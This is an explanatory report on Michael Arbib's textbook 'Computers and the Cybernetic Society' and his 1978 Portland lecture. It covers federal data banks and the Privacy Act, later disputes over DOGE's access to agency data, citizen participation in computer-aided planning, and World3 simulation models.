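# Michael Arbib's "Computers and the Cybernetic Society" on the social effects of computing

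## What is the book, and why did a brain theorist write it?

*Computers and the Cybernetic Society* is an introductory textbook on computing by Michael Arbib, a mathematician known for his work in brain theory, the attempt to explain how brains work using mathematical and computer models. Academic Press published it in New York in 1977 and released a second edition in 1984. Arbib explains what a program is and how a computer stores and moves information, and between these lessons he discusses privacy, work, war and democracy.

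Other textbooks of the time had a similar mix. A library catalogue lists Arbib's second edition beside Richard Hamming's *Computers and Society* (1972) and Donald Sanders's *Computers in Society* (1973). Arbib, though, came to the subject from cybernetics.

### Cybernetics and the cybernetic society

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, especially through feedback. A feedback system measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to determine what it does next. The standard example is a household thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with the temperature someone has set. If the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the furnace on, and when the room reaches the set temperature, it switches the furnace off. Engineers call this negative feedback because the system acts to reduce the difference between the two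 temperatures. The thermostat needs no information about why the room is cold, so it responds the same way to an open window and a January night.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1948 in a book about control and communication "in the Animal and the Machine". Arbib (2025) still takes that subtitle as his starting point in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*. Wiener extended the subject to society in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), subtitled *Cybernetics and Society*. He kept many of its comments in a later book, which treated the social consequences in more detail. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes the general idea that complex systems, including living organisms, brains and societies, regulate themselves through the feedback of information.

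If that is right about societies, then a census or an election is part of how a country steers itself, and a computer that speeds up or distorts either one changes how the country governs itself. Someone who studies feedback in brains would then have good reason to study governments too.

"Cybernetic society" is the book's name for a society in which computers and flows of information shape planning, work and government. Parkman (1972) had already used the phrase as the title of a book on technology and industrial life, *The Cybernetic Society*. The nearest thing to a definition in Arbib's own words is in *Participation and Alienation in Large Democracies* (Arbib, 1978), a talk given at Portland State University on 27 June 1978. In it, Arbib described a society "well on its way" to doing more and more of its planning with the help of computers, and asked what it would be like to be a citizen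 of it.

### Arbib before the book

Arbib was born in England in 1940, grew up mostly in Australia, and took an honours degree in pure mathematics at the University of Sydney. His honours thesis dealt with Turing machines and finite automata, which are abstract models of a computer, and with neural nets, which are simplified models of connected nerve cells. He then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Wiener was one of his advisers and he also worked with Warren McCulloch, co-inventor of the artificial neural network. He received his doctorate in 1963.

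His first book, *Brains, Machines and Mathematics*, followed in 1964. According to the *Michael Arbib Brief Curriculum Vitae*, the book's title sums up his career. The brain is not a computer in the current technological sense, it says, but we can learn much about machines from studying brains, and vice versa. After a lecture tour of Europe and the Soviet Union, he published a survey of cybernetics in the Eastern bloc in 1966. He spent five years at Stanford, and in 1970 the University of Massachusetts at Amherst made him founding chairman of its Department of Computer and Information Science. He stayed until 1986, so both editions of *Computers and the Cybernetic Society* date from his years there.

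The *Brief Curriculum Vitae* presents the textbook, in a single sentence, as an expression of Arbib's concern for the social implications of computer science. That concern was several years old by 1977. In 1973 he had published a seventeen-page essay, "Man-machine symbiosis and the evolution of human freedom", in *The American Scholar*, a magazine for general readers. A reading list from the Australian National University still includes it with a 2022 article on bosses and surveillance at work. "Man-machine symbiosis" was a borrowed term. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had used a version of it in 1960 for a close working partnership between people and computers.

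On 31 October of the same year, the California radio station KPFA broadcast a 73-minute talk that Arbib had given at what was then California State University, San Francisco. It was titled *Intelligent machines* (1973) and subtitled "partner or master?". The two titles show what he was thinking about four years before the textbook, but not how he answered the question or what he thought would happen to human freedom.

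Much later Arbib traced the interest back a little further, writing that the implications of brain science and artificial intelligence for human-machine symbiosis "have long concerned me". He gave much of the credit to the neurophysiologist Curt Bell. He also pointed to two of his own works from 1972, an essay arguing for "a marriage of science and intuition" in dealing with complex systems and *The Metaphorical Brain*, an introduction to cybernetics. Wiener may also have influenced him, since Arbib was his student and could hardly have missed that he wrote about society.

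### Two editions

The first edition has 494 pages, plus front matter. Its title page credits "many exercises" to Jonathan V. Post, and the Texas A&M library record of the 1977 edition lists Post as co-author. The second edition, which Academic Press issued from Orlando, has 491 pages, and the library record of the 1984 edition lists Arbib alone. A bibliography from the Cybernetics Society lists Jeffrey Bonar as co-author of the 1984 book, but no other record does.

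The changes Arbib made between the two editions are hard to establish. The later edition has sections on personal computers, expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field) and office automation. These sections may have been new or much enlarged, since their subjects were lively in the early 1980s. The two editions have the same number of pages, but that doesn't settle the question.

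The publisher's full contents list for *Computers and the Cybernetic Society* (Arbib, 1984) shows that students read about society and politics before programming. Chapter 1 covers the design of social systems "in a free society" and the role of computer networks in national and international politics. It also introduces public-information networks, through which citizens can get information.

Chapter 2 introduces the program through a simple robot, a digital wristwatch and a walk through a computer center, then covers a payroll job and time-sharing, in which many users share one computer. Chapter 3 covers graphics, networks and microcomputers, and then how to write very large programs. It includes program validation, which means checking that a program does what its specification says. In Portland, Arbib connected this seemingly technical topic to privacy law, arguing that legislation about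 the proper use of computers calls for programs that inspectors can check.

The two strands are closest together in Chapter 4, which is about data banks, the 1970s term for stored collections of computer records together with the programs for querying and updating them. Arbib begins with an airline reservation system, an example most readers would have come across, and goes on to security, the "checkless society" and a sampler of computer crimes. The chapter ends with privacy and the Privacy Act of 1974, the American law on federal records about individuals.

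The next two chapters are mainly technical and are the closest to Arbib's own research. Chapter 5 begins with an overview of the brain, then covers robots, language and expert systems. Chapter 6 teaches simulation, starting with the idea of a system's state and with negative feedback. Students then work through models of prey and predators and of a firm's inventory, and finish with models of the entire world, where simulation becomes a way of arguing about the human future. These include *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that projected population, industry and resources into the 21st century. The final heading is "The Danger of Despair".

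Chapters 7 and 8 deal mainly with social matters. Chapter 7 covers computers in schools, the news, libraries, factories and offices, and includes a section on automation and the unions. Chapter 8, on politics, covers planning networks (linked computers, models and people used to prepare public decisions), democracy and war. Its last section, "A Brain for Planet Earth", is about going from regional simulations to global networks. That title is the clearest sign in the chapter of Arbib's work as a brain theorist.

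Chapter 9 then turns to the hardware and follows a computer as it fetches and carries out a single instruction, ADD 37. Arbib presumably put this last so that readers could follow the rest of the book without it.

The publisher aims the book at students and instructors in computer science and cybernetics, and its layout suggests a beginner's course. Chapter 1 and each of the 25 numbered sections after it end with a summary, a list of glossary words, exercises and suggestions for further reading. The social chapters follow the same format, so students had exercises on democracy as well as on compiling.

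### Reception

Few records of the book's reception survive, and they all concern the first edition. Lee Cooprider's one-page *Review of "Computers and the Cybernetic Society by Michael A. Arbib"* (1978) appeared in the newsletter of SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Roger Elliott reviewed the book for *Interfaces*, a journal of management science, in a batch of reviews by Elliott, Lowe and colleagues that also covered books on linear regression and strategic planning. The index entries don't show whether either reviewer liked it.

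Arbib published a long memoir, *From Cybernetics to Brain Theory, and More*, in 2018. Érdi (2018) announced it to fellow computational neuroscientists in *Michael Arbib's autobiography is now open*. The memoir would be the natural place to look for Arbib's own view of how the textbook fared.

### The Portland lecture

The text of both editions, including the prefaces, was unavailable for this report. The 1984 contents list is the main evidence for what Arbib covered, but its headings show only which subjects he dealt with, so the main evidence for what he argued is the Portland lecture.

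The lecture is a good but limited substitute. It was part of a series on ecosystems, and the archive lists Arbib's talk as 1 hour 23 minutes long. Most of the audience were taking a course and had already spent the morning with him on computer models of ecology and the environment. The recording covers the afternoon session, on citizens and government.

The archive's record dates the talk 27 June 1978, but the transcript, which the university library had made from the tape in 2020, is headed June 27, 1963. The later date is certainly right, because Arbib discusses the Privacy Act of 1974, recommends an article about President Carter from that month's *New York Review of Books*, and returns several times to Proposition 13, the measure cutting property taxes that Californians passed in June 1978. In June 1963 Arbib was 23, and he received his doctorate that year.

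By 1978 the first edition had been out for about a year, and Arbib was very likely lecturing from it in his talk that year. He uses the airline reservation system to explain databases, then discusses the Privacy Act, the validation and rewriting of large programs, and later computerized libraries and a newspaper that readers can question. All of these topics have headings in the 1984 second edition. He also sums up the effects of the Privacy Act under the words "implications and developments", the title of the matching passage in Chapter 4. But the talk came six years before that edition, and he may have changed his mind on particular points. He was also speaking off the cuff, with some of his slides missing and the rest out of order.

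Arbib warned the audience that relatively little of what he said had to do with computer technology as such, and that much more of it was an attempt to say what one wants democracy to be. He called his opinions on that "somewhat left of center" and rather personal, and he hoped that listeners who disagreed would work out why he was wrong.

Arbib concluded that anyone who wants a repressive society can build it far more efficiently with computers, and that a government that wants to ignore people's needs "can ignore them in fractions of a second". But he held that computers are just as necessary for a society with a high standard of living, room for individuality and a government that responds to its citizens. He thought the outcome would depend on what people demanded and how they had the systems designed. He started with the records that governments and companies keep on individuals.

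## What did Arbib say about data banks and privacy, and was he right?

In Portland, Arbib used airline reservations to explain data banks. With a clerk's help, a passenger can ask about the schedule, a particular flight or a booking, and can change the booking. The request travels by telephone line to a central computer, and the answer comes back at once. The user can only query and update the records.

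When an airline sets up a data bank, a systems programmer chooses whether schedules, flights and passengers get separate levels, how to link the levels, and what each file may hold. These choices determine what anyone can later find out about passengers, who never see them being made. For instance, if each passenger's record links to every flight that person has taken, a clerk can quickly list years of travel. Arbib therefore treated setting up a data bank as a matter of policy as well as programming.

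He thought the reservation system "really rather amazing". He was less happy about what the federal government had been storing.

### The Senate's count

Arbib told his audience that a Senate subcommittee had found 858 federal data banks. Of these, he said, 29 held derogatory information on citizens and 457 had no explicit statutory authority. The figures of 858 and 29 match the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Federal Data Banks and Constitutional Rights* (1974), a survey of 54 agencies that Senator Sam Ervin had ordered. The data banks held more than 1.2 billion records. The 29 were "blacklists" ranging from the FBI's file of wanted persons to a housing department's list of debarred bidders.

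The third figure needs a correction. Ervin's staff analysed legal authority for only 544 data banks, because they sampled the Army's many repetitive ones. For 87 of the 544, the agency could cite a law that expressly authorised the data bank. The other 457 made up 84 percent of those analysed, but Arbib spoke as if they came out of 858, or 53 percent, which made the finding look milder than it was. A data bank without explicit authority wasn't necessarily illegal. For most of the 457, the agency could point to a program set up by Congress that needed the records or could use them, but for 96 it cited no authority.

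Arbib also said that in most cases people either didn't know about the records or couldn't see them. He was about half right. Of the data banks with an answer about whether they notified people, 42 percent did not, and another 27 percent left people to figure out for themselves that the records existed. But of those with an answer about access, two-thirds let people see at least part of their file, more than the staff had expected.

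The survey missed some data banks. The Interior Department refused to describe its files, and the General Services Administration didn't mention that it was planning FEDNET, a network to centralise many agencies' data processing. Ervin's staff learned of some systems by luck, once from a Secret Service memorandum that arrived in an unmarked envelope.

### How a record does harm

Arbib explained his worries through stories. In one, a company refused a friend a credit card without giving a reason. The friend went to court and learned that a firm collected court records and sold them to companies that rated people's credit. He had been confused with another man of the same name, who had been in a bad car crash and hadn't paid the debts from it. The friend got his file corrected, but nobody had kept track of which other companies had received the false entry, so he couldn't know where it would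 turn up.

True information can also do harm when the reader lacks the context. On a train in 1956, Arbib lent money for dinner to a man travelling from Peking to a post at the Chinese mission. The "Red Chinese consul" paid him back on a platform at Copenhagen railway station. Arbib thought that in the late 1960s the bare fact that he had taken money from the consul would probably have lost him a security clearance. He couldn't have explained it if he hadn't known it was in his file.

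Harmless records can form a damaging pattern. Suppose the man next to you on a plane has Mafia connections, the person ahead of you at the bank does too, and the Mafia supplies your supermarket's canned tomatoes. Three data banks might each hold one of these facts, and anyone who combined them could make you look like a Mafia associate.

Only the friend's story involves actual harm. Arbib didn't know whether the Copenhagen file existed, and he went on to call such examples "fantasy stories". The Mafia case still matters most of the three for what came later, because a right to correct errors doesn't help when every record is accurate.

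The Senate survey gives some support to the worry about false data. Of the data banks with reported sources, 71 percent drew on existing records, so a mistake in one file could easily pass into another. The Defense Supply Agency even kept a file of allegations that investigators had found baseless.

### What the Privacy Act did

Congress passed the Privacy Act in the same year as the survey. As Arbib explained, an agency that collects information from people must tell them how it will use the information and where it will keep and send it. The agency can't transfer the information to another data bank without explicit authority. Someone who suspects that a federal file has lost them a job can see the file and have errors corrected.

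Arbib recognized that criminal investigations are an exception, since the FBI can hardly tell the Mafia what is in its files. But people who distrust their government worry about FBI files most of all. He wanted much tighter restrictions on investigative files to keep them from becoming "a hiding place for political files".

Arbib doubted that the limits on transfer were tight enough, citing the fine print of the income tax instructions. As he recalled it, the law punished taxpayers who left questions unanswered, and the government could pass their answers to any federal agency and to any foreign government with which they had economic dealings. He probably overstated how freely the government could share them. In a later version, the IRS's *Privacy Act Notice* (1999), other federal agencies may receive returns "as provided by law", states and cities may receive them to carry out their own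 tax laws, and certain foreign governments may receive them under tax treaties. Congress had tightened the confidentiality of tax returns in 1976, so the 1978 wording was probably closer to the 1999 notice than to Arbib's paraphrase. He was right, though, about the larger problem of loose limits on transfer. The Privacy Act lets an agency disclose records without consent for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, and agencies came to interpret that phrase broadly.

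Arbib didn't mention two other weaknesses of the Act, which William Porter of the MITRE Corporation had described in Computers and People (1976). First, the Act gave some duties to the agency that "maintains" records and others to the agency that "controls" them, so the responsible agency could change with the technology. If one agency gathers records from two others and does all the updating, only that agency has to comply with the Act's main requirements. If all three can update the records on line, all three may have to comply, and an injured citizen may not know which to sue. Second, the government owed damages only for intentional or willful violations, so a citizen harmed by a carelessly designed program could not recover any.

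Arbib wasn't sure whether any law covered data in private hands. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already required lenders who refused someone because of a credit report to name the agency that supplied it. If the agency then deleted an error, the person could ask it to notify recent recipients of the report.

### Validation and the aroused public

Arbib wanted anyone who builds a data bank to state precisely what the data may be used for, and to strictly limit and log transfers, so that a person who suffers harm can "follow the thread back". Little of this was new, since Ervin had asked for similar limits in his preface to the survey and the Privacy Act already required federal agencies to record certain disclosures.

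Arbib's more original suggestion was to use program validation to enforce privacy laws. If a law forbade certain transfers of data, an agency could hand the inspector a listing of a hundred thousand program instructions and say "We've done it!", and the inspector would have to take its word. With program validation, programmers would keep a specification of what the program should do alongside the instructions, and check that the two match. If the specification allowed records to go only to one named agency, with each transfer logged, the inspector could check every instruction that sends data out against that rule.

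Arbib proposed "district computer attorneys" for this work, people with a law degree and a master's degree in systems programming. They would check that the specification satisfied the law and that the program satisfied the specification. He offered them as an example of the new jobs computing would create. He said large programs would still have bugs after validation, and somebody would have to keep watching how they performed.

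A programmer can include privacy safeguards in a data bank or leave them out. Arbib thought the outcome would depend on "an aroused public" ready to go to court and make life uncomfortable for bureaucrats. He also thought a government intent on repression would omit the safeguards.

Events before 1978 partly support his view. In the late 1960s, public and congressional opposition forced the executive branch to abandon a planned National Data Center. Later, after a long investigation by Ervin's subcommittee, the Defense Department destroyed several hundred thousand Army surveillance files on civilians' political activities. But the public had learned of the Army's system through a magazine article. People can't object to a data bank they have never heard of, so Arbib's aroused public depends on the government disclosing what it holds or on somebody leaking it.

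### Payment and crime

The book's section "Computers, Cash, and Crime" covers computer crimes and the "checkless society", a term then used for an economy in which people pay by electronic transfer instead of paper check. Arbib discussed neither subject when he spoke in Portland about data banks.

Both subjects bear on Arbib's examples. Someone who pays cash for tomatoes usually leaves no record of the buyer, while an electronic payment ties the purchase to a name. The Senate survey had already linked predictions of a "cashless society" with fears about financial privacy. It also described security weak enough to give a criminal a chance of getting in. One Air Force office kept its file in a career counselor's desk. A Treasury enforcement network had about 500 remote terminals, and unauthorised access to any one of them would have put the whole system at risk.

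### Pooling the government's files

Arbib expected the Privacy Act to reduce the flow of information between federal data banks. This was already proving wrong when he spoke, because in November 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had begun comparing welfare rolls with the federal payroll to find employees who were drawing benefits improperly. This technique, called computer matching, lists the people who appear in both files. Agencies justified it as a routine use. By the time of Arbib's second edition, Pisani (1984), in *Computers and the Future of Privacy*, was reporting that links between databases were growing rapidly in both government and industry.

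Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which regulates matching but doesn't forbid it. For the matches it covers, agencies must sign a written agreement that states the purpose and legal authority, and a board within the agency must approve it. Before cutting off someone's benefits, the agency generally has to verify the result independently and give the person a chance to contest it. These protections would have helped Arbib's friend if his trouble had been with a federal agency. The Act exempts some matches, including some for law enforcement and tax purposes.

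A much larger test began in 2025, when President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), at first under Elon Musk, and its staff sought wide access to agencies' computer systems. In March, Trump also ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. Labor unions sued, arguing that DOGE's access to records at the Education Department, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management violated federal privacy laws.

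District judge Deborah Boardman blocked the access, but an appeals panel suspended her order in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In August the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled two to one for the government. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Appeals court allows DOGE access to sensitive data at several agencies* (2025), the majority relied on a Supreme Court decision that June about Social Security records. The Supreme Court's order let DOGE staff see those records "in order for those members to do their work" (quoted in MeriTalk).

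That is much less precise than a statement of what the data may be used for. Judge Julius Richardson, who wrote for the majority in August, reasoned that DOGE's staff had a "broad and open-ended duty" to improve efficiency and could hardly know what needed improving before they had looked, Government Executive (2025) reported. Requiring them to explain in advance what they needed and why would be asking for "something just short of clairvoyance". That is a fair argument about anyone sent to repair an unfamiliar computer system. But a purpose as broad as efficiency rules out almost no use of the data, and Arbib didn't say who should decide whether a stated purpose is precise enough.

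In April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit, also divided, threw out the limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026), the court found that the challengers hadn't shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without early relief. Arbib's stories help explain why such harm is hard to show. His friend didn't know where the false entry would hurt him next, and a person who loses a clearance over a secret file can't use that file as evidence.

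None of these rulings finally settles whether the access was lawful. In July 2026 a federal court in Virginia refused to dismiss a suit over Treasury and personnel records, according to EPIC's *Challenge to DOGE’s Unlawful Seizure of Payment System Data Advances* (2026), a press release from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, one of the plaintiffs. The public did go to court, as Arbib had hoped, but in the Fourth Circuit cases DOGE regained its access while the litigation continued.

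Arbib himself wanted officials to use federal data banks to check whether a new welfare formula or a change to Medicaid was "cost-effective and humanly effective as well", which might well require combining the data banks. Supporters of combining federal data make a similar case today. Critics, among them Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, answer that the fight against fraud and waste has become a pretext for amassing information about people.

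### Data brokers

The firm that sold court records in Arbib's story was a data broker, as people now call a company that collects and sells personal information. The Privacy Act has never covered such firms. The bill described in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* left private data banks to a commission, which would study them and recommend any changes in the law.

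The trade has since grown enormously. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission reported that one broker had 3,000 categories of data for nearly every American consumer. Brokers work much like the Mafia in Arbib's example, combining purchases, addresses and public records that reveal little separately. Arbib warned that private people as well as governments could do this, but he seems not to have expected the government to buy data from them. US intelligence agencies buy commercial data, as an official report released in 2023 acknowledged. Limits on transfers between federal data banks do not prevent this.

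Public anger has had some effect here too. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a set of compact discs with data on about 120 million Americans. About 30,000 people asked the companies to remove their names, and the companies cancelled the product in January 1991. Data brokers kept selling similar information in ways that consumers were less likely to notice.

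### Who inspects the programs?

The district computer attorney never became a profession. The closest equivalents are probably Europe's data protection authorities. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has empowered them to audit organisations and gain access to their data-processing equipment.

The European Commission now has a related power over artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and restrict their access to the market, The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...". The AI Act, the law that grants this power, also lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request source code.

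These inspectors have a harder job than the attorneys Arbib described, who would compare instructions with a specification. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no specification lists what each number should do. Evaluators mostly have to run the model and see what it does, so they may find forbidden behaviour but can't prove that it will never occur.

Arbib's method suits an ordinary data bank much better, because an inspector can check whether the program follows a rule such as "log every transfer". It would not have settled the DOGE cases, which were about who could have access. A program can meet its specification and still give millions of records to anyone officials have authorised to see them.

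## How did he think citizens should take part in a society planned by computer?

Arbib thought the world had become too complicated for governments to plan without computers. He also thought many voters already felt shut out, and he devoted much of the Portland lecture to how they could take part.

His main evidence was Proposition 13, California's new cut in property taxes. Arbib thought it reflected a feeling that government had become a machine that kept itself going whatever voters did. Guests from Los Angeles had told him that their property tax would have doubled from $2,800 to $5,600 without the measure. With it they would pay $800, which he thought was too little to fund essential services once the state had used up its surplus. He thought taxpayers had overcorrected because officials had given them too little attention.

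Arbib thought citizens needed more than elections to take part in planning. A choice between two or three parties can't express everything a citizen cares about, and candidates can win votes with rhetoric while avoiding hard problems. He thought one-party states were no better, because leaders who never debate an opposition lose sight of the alternatives. Voters also need to understand the issues, but a government that tries to educate them may end up giving them propaganda. He therefore wanted people to have sources of information besides the government, and he hoped computers would provide some.

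### Push-button democracy and rule by planners

Arbib rejected two extremes. One was "push-button democracy", in which every home has a small computer attached to the television. At 6:30 each evening the newsreader Walter Cronkite explains the issues of the day, viewers press buttons to vote, and by the end of the program he announces the ten new laws the American people have passed. Arbib objected that nobody could know enough to vote well on so many issues. People voting that fast could give only a gut reaction, and to study every issue first they would need "a 56-hour day".

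Phones and the internet have since made instant national votes technically easy, but people have no more time to study the issues than they did then, so his objection still holds. It is much weaker, though, against an occasional referendum than against voting on everything.

At the other extreme, citizens leave the decisions to planners, who have the simulations and the databases. Arbib answered that planners "can work towards publicly defined goals, but cannot set them". During an energy crisis, for example, a country might try to use as little fuel as possible, or it might seek an international balance of power that would let it use as much of the available fuel as possible. A computer model can help find an efficient way to pursue either goal, but it can't determine which one the country should choose.

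Umpleby had looked for a middle way in *Citizen Sampling Simulations*, proposing that experts and the public use teaching computers to discuss medium- and long-range planning. He thought of the teaching computer as a mass medium with feedback, since the audience could answer. Arbib's version centred on the planners' own programs.

### A loop that includes the public

Arbib proposed a feedback loop connecting the public, the politicians and the professional planners, whom he also called technocrats. In one of his examples, disabled people complain that too many buildings lack a proper entrance, and a politician turns the complaint into a specific policy. The technocrats work out how to carry it out. The politician then asks the public how happy they are with the result, and the process starts again. As with a thermostat, the results guide what happens next, but the public can also change the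 goal.

A loop like this could exist without computers, but Arbib also wanted to open the planning programs to everyone. Someone who reads about a new plan in the newspaper should be able to go to a terminal, find out how the plan works, perhaps run part of it, and check whether it has left something out. Arbib imagined a citizen reporting back, "I tried this run and I got the following ridiculous results." People could also give their opinions after television programs on public issues, as part of a national debate rather than a binding vote.

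Arbib said most of us won't care to do this checking, but it will be reassuring to know that somebody who cares can. His proposal is much more realistic than push-button democracy, because a few persistent people can find a mistake on behalf of everyone else. But most citizens would have to trust the few who check.

The non-binding opinions are a weaker part of the plan, because officials can collect them and then do what they had already intended. Rheingold later worried in *The Virtual Community* that online communities could lure people into "an attractively packaged substitute for democratic discourse". Arbib said that officials should want to help people and should change rules that don't solve their problems, but he didn't explain what would make them do so.

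### Why plans miss what the public wants

Arbib gave several reasons why even well-meaning planners can fail. One is that their models may be inaccurate. For instance, planners might expect a region to use far more electricity, then find five years later that consumption has fallen because people have become more energy-conscious.

The public may also have stated its goals badly. People vote for a plan they like, the technocrats do their honest best to carry it out, and after a few years the voters realise it wasn't what they wanted. Arbib compared this to fairy tales in which three wishes go wrong.

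Goals can also conflict. Arbib once remarked to a Californian that people wanted lower property taxes but didn't want to give up any benefits, and the man replied that they did want to give up "everybody else's". Finally, programmers can be incompetent or "nasty people", so the public has to watch them too.

Open planning programs would help with some of these problems more than others. A citizen who knows a region well may spot a bad forecast. Simulating a plan in advance might also reveal in an evening an unwanted result that voters would otherwise take years to discover. But Arbib still needed politicians to decide whose benefits to cut, because no simulation can settle that.

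### Can anyone be a citizen of a system?

The political theorist Sheldon Wolin thought there was a more basic problem than bad forecasts. Arbib had given his class Wolin's essay "Carter and the New Constitution" (The New York Review of Books, 1 June 1978). Cane (2018), in *Sheldon Wolin and Democracy*, places Wolin's work within a wider critique of "technocratic liberalism" after the Second World War.

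Wolin argued that "system" was replacing "constitution" as the idea through which Americans understood their common life. A constitution had once meant the way of life of a people in a particular place, with a history. He thought a system had no ties to a particular people, place or history, because its identity came from the kind of rationality built into it. He saw the change in President Carter, who promised compassion and competence almost together. Wolin thought that compassion grows out of life in a particular community, while a manager can practise competence anywhere.

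Wolin's most powerful point was that people must give something up to enter a system: "language must be turned into messages", actions into inputs, hopes into costs, and poor people's lives into acceptable statistics. Whatever doesn't fit stays outside. He asked what it could mean to be a citizen of a system, and concluded that this was a constitution without citizens, "fit only for abandonment".

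Arbib read the essay's last paragraph aloud but skipped this passage with "and so on and so on", and his reply deals mainly with a different charge, that systems analysis makes every place the same. He said it doesn't have to. He thought the danger lies in "accepting formulas" without thinking, and by formulas he also meant infant formula. Companies had sold it in poor countries where the water was often impure and mothers sometimes diluted the powder until it no longer nourished the child. Arbib thought a good systems analyst would have started from the local conditions, including history, resources and what people prefer.

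He also argued that computers can "mass-produce individuality". Just as a computerised assembly line can make every car different, a government program could fit its help to each person's needs. He expected much legislation to become branches in a computer program, with different provisions for different cases. Such a program would need detailed information about everyone it served, which raises again the privacy problems of data banks.

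Arbib also pointed out that mine owners had exploited workers for centuries before computers existed. He said that if a government uses income figures, people should at least be able to see and debate them.

This answers the charge of uniformity well, but it doesn't answer the passage he left out. An analyst who includes a town's history as a "local condition" still has to turn it into something the program can use. Citizens could complain about what had been lost, but only outside the program.

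Arbib's feedback loop can keep a government responsive only if the public forms its opinions with some independence. Wolin also questioned that independence. He wrote that the press and television shape what people think and that pollsters then report the results back to them, so that later polls confirm the success of the program.

### Deference to experts

The computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz worried that citizens would stop judging for themselves. In a public lecture, *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, Mowshowitz (1977) recalled that at the height of the Vietnam controversy officials had told Americans that foreign policy was too complex for the average citizen. That moved the debate from whether the country should pursue its aims to how. He thought people were getting used to deferring to experts, and that judgment, like a physical skill, weakens without practice.

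Arbib and Mowshowitz agreed that experts shouldn't set the public's goals, but Mowshowitz argued that experts' methods often do so. His main example was California, where analysts had tried to apply systems analysis to welfare in the 1960s. Drawing on a study by Ida Hoos, he said that the analysts knew little about welfare and had modelled its information needs around what computers could do. Officials said they wanted real reform, but because computers are good at keeping track of transactions, he argued, efforts to rationalise welfare concentrated on controlling fraud and standardising reports, which could increase surveillance of the poor without a vote.

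He also gave an example of knowledge that no data bank would hold. The medical sociologist Edward Peeples had collected anecdotal evidence that thousands of poor Americans relied on pet food for a significant part of their diet. Peeples rejected calls for a national survey because people were unlikely to volunteer something so humiliating. Planners who insist on "hard data" could therefore conclude that the problem doesn't exist.

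Arbib said people could program a computer either to protect citizens or not to. Mowshowitz called it wishful thinking to suppose that computers could spread power as easily as they concentrated it, since large organisations were buying them to increase control. The abstract of *Information Systems and Public Planning* (1971) gives this some support, describing public planners "eagerly" contracting for elaborate systems to make their operations more efficient. Mowshowitz thought better design would do little while that remained the purpose. If a computer saved caseworkers time, for example, their managers would give them more clients.

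Arbib only partly answers this worry. Open programs would let outsiders see the experts' assumptions, and experts whose work anyone can check have less authority to demand deference. But Mowshowitz thought there was no substitute for universal participation, while Arbib was content with a few interested people, who would probably be experts of another kind. Arbib also started with a plan that somebody had already commissioned, and they may have made the most important choices by then. J. C. R. Licklider went further, wanting the public to have the means to take part in decisions about computer technology itself, in a 1980 passage quoted in Plurality's *The Lost Dao*.

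### Models of the world

Citizens who want to challenge a plan need some idea of how a simulation works, which Arbib explains in Chapter 6 of his textbook. According to the library's summary of his morning lecture in Portland, *Environmental Simulation and Long-Term Planning* (1978), he stressed the need for planning in a world of complex technology and limited resources.

Models such as the one behind *The Limits to Growth* treat the world as a set of stocks, which flows fill and drain. At each step the computer applies a simple rule:

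new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Suppose a town has 10,000 people, with 3 births and 2 deaths a year for every 100 people. After one year, 300 births and 200 deaths bring the population to 10,100. The next year there are 303 births and 202 deaths, because the number of each depends on the population. This is a feedback loop, and a large model has many that affect each other.

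Jay Forrester of MIT developed this method for companies and cities before he applied it to the world. His early world model had five variables: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution (Hecox, *Limits to Growth Revisited*, 1976). A team under Dennis Meadows expanded it into World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. Brian Hayes counts about 150 equations in World3 and more than 400 constants and other values that the modellers had to supply (*Computation and the Human Predicament*, American Scientist, 2012). In the standard run, the world exhausts its nonrenewable resources by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population then fall steeply. If the user doubles the resources, pollution causes a collapse a few decades later.

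Critics attacked almost every part of the World3 model. It combines coal, iron and diamonds into one generic resource, and it uses global averages that hide the difference between rich and poor countries. The modellers were very unsure of many of their numbers but did no statistical analysis of the errors. Arbib's contents list puts "Garbage In/Garbage Out" just before *The Limits to Growth* and "A Regional Approach to Global Planning" just after it. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel later built a world model that allowed for regional differences.

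Someone who only changes a model's settings would probably never learn of some of the modellers' choices. In World3, for example, health services, food, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy. The modellers multiplied these effects together, so a total loss of health services would have cut life expectancy to zero, and they had to set limits of 20 and 80 years to prevent absurd results. If they had added the effects instead, the same loss would only have removed one influence.

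The public had little chance to examine any of it in 1972. Hecox recounts that the publishers hired a public relations firm and presented the book to 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution, and newspapers spread its warnings of collapse. Most of the criticism came more slowly, in academic journals. Hecox argued that governments couldn't democratically adopt or sustain policies based on such models unless the public understood the debate. Forrester told a congressional committee that governments should reduce investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Arbib said planners couldn't make this kind of choice for the public.

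"A Brain for Planet Earth" includes the headings "Grand Aims and Realistic Subgoals" and "The Diversity of Nation-States". In Portland, Arbib warned against using one country's formula everywhere, and linking regional models would fit that warning. In his brain theory, he also stressed cooperation among many regions over control by a single centre, so he may have imagined something similar for nations.

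Later writers used the comparison differently. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* applies it to the self-organising network of people, computers and knowledge that grew up around the internet. Unlike Arbib's networks, this one was not designed for planning.

### The newspaper, the library and the phone bill

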